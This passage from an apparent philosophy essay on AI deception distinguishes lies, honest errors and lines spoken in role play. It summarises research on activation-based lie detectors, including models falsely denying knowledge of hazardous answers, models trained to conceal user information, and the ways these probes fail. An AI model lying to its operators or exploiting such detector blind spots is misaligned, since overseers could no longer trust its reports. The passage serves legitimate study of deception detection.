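Both interpretations make backing up the better choice. We can construct others by changing the credence in an outcome from *p* to *q* and multiplying the costs under that outcome by *p*/*q*. This leaves the expected costs the same, because *q* × (*p*/*q*) = *p*. Rationality alone doesn't rule out the second interpretation, because an agent with those attitudes would be rational, though it seems odd that a backup would be four times as costly when nothing goes wrong. An interpreter has to justify some further constraint, and Ashby thinks interpretivists need to do this kind of work.

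Evidence from inside the agent could help decide between the two interpretations. Suppose a state in the network increases with every report that the update has crashed elsewhere, and also leads the agent to warn other users. If the state behaves like a credence of 0.2 in both roles, that supports the first interpretation. But if the network computes only the expected costs, there may be nothing inside it that favours either interpretation. Knowing more about the surroundings would not help, although it does in the Twin Earth case. There may then be no fact about which credence the agent has.

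Ashby argues against interpretivism, so the argument applies less to theories that also appeal to what normally causes a state. Chalmers takes such causes seriously, and they could rule out some of the competing interpretations. Ashby doesn't reject attributions of attitudes altogether, and sees a choice between giving up interpretivism and defending stricter constraints.

### A lie, an error and a line in a role

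Deception is a good test case because it involves beliefs, goals and the outside world. On the standard definitions given by Williams and colleagues, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief, and lying means asserting something false that you don't believe. You can deceive without lying, as a footballer does with a feint, and you can say something false without lying if you are mistaken, joking or playing a role.

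Suppose an agent tells the reservoir's operator "Tank 7 is full" when the tank is empty.

| | What the agent believes | Why it produces the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The tank is empty | To make the operator think it is full |
| Honest error | The tank is full | To inform the operator |
| Line in a role | The tank is empty | To play a character in a story |

The lie and the error differ in what the agent believes, and we should expect an internal difference. An agent that believes the tank is empty will usually act on that belief in other situations, for instance by not trying to pump water from the tank.

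Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects to definitions that call a statement deceptive because of its effect on the listener, since they would count honest errors as deception. For example, there is no seahorse emoji, but people on internet forums say there is, so a language model trained on their posts may repeat the claim and convince a user. On Thormann's definition, a system deceives only if it believes the truth, wants the listener to believe something false, and believes that what it does will have that effect. He uses "believe" and "want" in an undemanding sense, adapted from Chalmers, in which even a thermostat has beliefs and desires about the temperature.

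For deception, Thormann also requires the listener to end up with a false belief or miss out on a true one. Suppose the agent sends the same misleading message to two operators, and only one of them reads it. The agent can be in the same state both times, but it deceives only the operator who reads the message. So the agent's internal states don't determine whether deception succeeds, even if all content is narrow. The attempt to deceive is a better candidate for something a researcher could find inside the network.

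### Looking for the difference in activations

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied lies and honest answers with exactly the same wording. When asked whether it knew the answers to hazardous questions, a version of Llama 3.3 replied "I do not know the answer." 78 times when tests had shown that it did know, and 112 times when the denial was honest. To look for the difference, they took 60 other questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and put the same denials after all of them. The average difference in activations between the two groups was their "knowledge direction".

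This direction separated the lies from the identical honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on a fourth. Directions based on honest and deceptive role play mostly responded to the wording of the reply. The positive results are encouraging, but the lies and the honest denials followed different questions, so the activations would have differed anyway. A simple text classifier distinguished the 60 answerable questions from the 60 unanswerable ones with 95% accuracy, so the direction might partly reflect the kind of question rather than whether the model knew the answer.

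Al Zami and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to conceal the user's gender. For comparison, they gave the same transcripts to the original models. This isolates the lie better, because only the weights differ. On these lies, the knowledge direction did slightly better than random directions for a Llama model and failed for a Mistral model.

Role play is harder to classify, because a model may "believe" one thing as an assistant and another as a character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models, some as ordinary assistants and some playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant, even if it fits the character. The flat-earther's claim that the earth is flat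 is a lie by this definition, though Williams and colleagues would say it isn't. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the definition for safety reasons, since users see the same false statement either way.

They tested eight existing probes, and many failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same instructions to play a character. In further tests, they separated truth from things that often accompany it. In one, they asked the model for an answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. In another, the model played someone who believed that 7 × 6 = 13. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these further tests. A new probe, whose training data included correct answers that broke an instruction, passed them all and best separated true from false answers in role play.

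The new probe's success suggests that the models still carry information about the facts while playing a character who denies them. But a probe that flags every departure from those facts will flag both the lie about tank 7 and a false line spoken in character. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to find another state that records the sentence's purpose. Such a state should exist if the model is following instructions to play a character, because it would say something else without them.

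### What a detector of activations cannot see

The difference between lying and playing a role may sometimes be outside the model. Suppose two companies give the same model the same instruction to play a reservoir manager who insists that every tank is full. One company sells a comedy game whose players know that the manager is a character. The other hides the instruction and presents the manager as a real adviser. If a player and a customer of the second company type the same question, the model goes through exactly the same states and gives the same answer, but only the customer of the second company is likely to be misled.

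It is probably better to say that the second company, rather than the model, is deceiving its customers, since the model has no information about how either company presents it. Someone might instead argue that the answer is fiction in the first case and an assertion in the second, because this depends on what the speaker and listener both take for granted. The same internal state would then lead to a lie in one conversation but not in the other. On either description, a detector that reads only activations must give the two answers the same score.

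Such a detector also can't establish whether the tank is full. If the agent mistakenly believes that an empty tank is full and says so, even a perfect lie detector won't flag the statement. If the agent believes the tank is empty and says it is full, but someone has just filled it, the detector may correctly flag an attempt to deceive even though the statement is true. To catch false statements as well as dishonest ones, the operator needs another source of information about the tank.

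Current detectors often miss differences that should also be inside the model. When Al Zami and colleagues set the thresholds of six detectors to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack the examples they need to evaluate these detectors, because it is hard to confidently label an AI system's behaviour as deceptive or honest. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds that earlier tests of honesty often confused a lack of knowledge with deception.

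Detection is even harder when labels depend on the setting. If researchers label the comedy game's answers "fiction" and the fake adviser's answers "lie", a detector will receive identical activations with opposite labels. With equal numbers of each, it can't be right more than half the time, however much data it has. Adding what each company's users know about the manager to its input would solve this, but the detector would then no longer use only activations.
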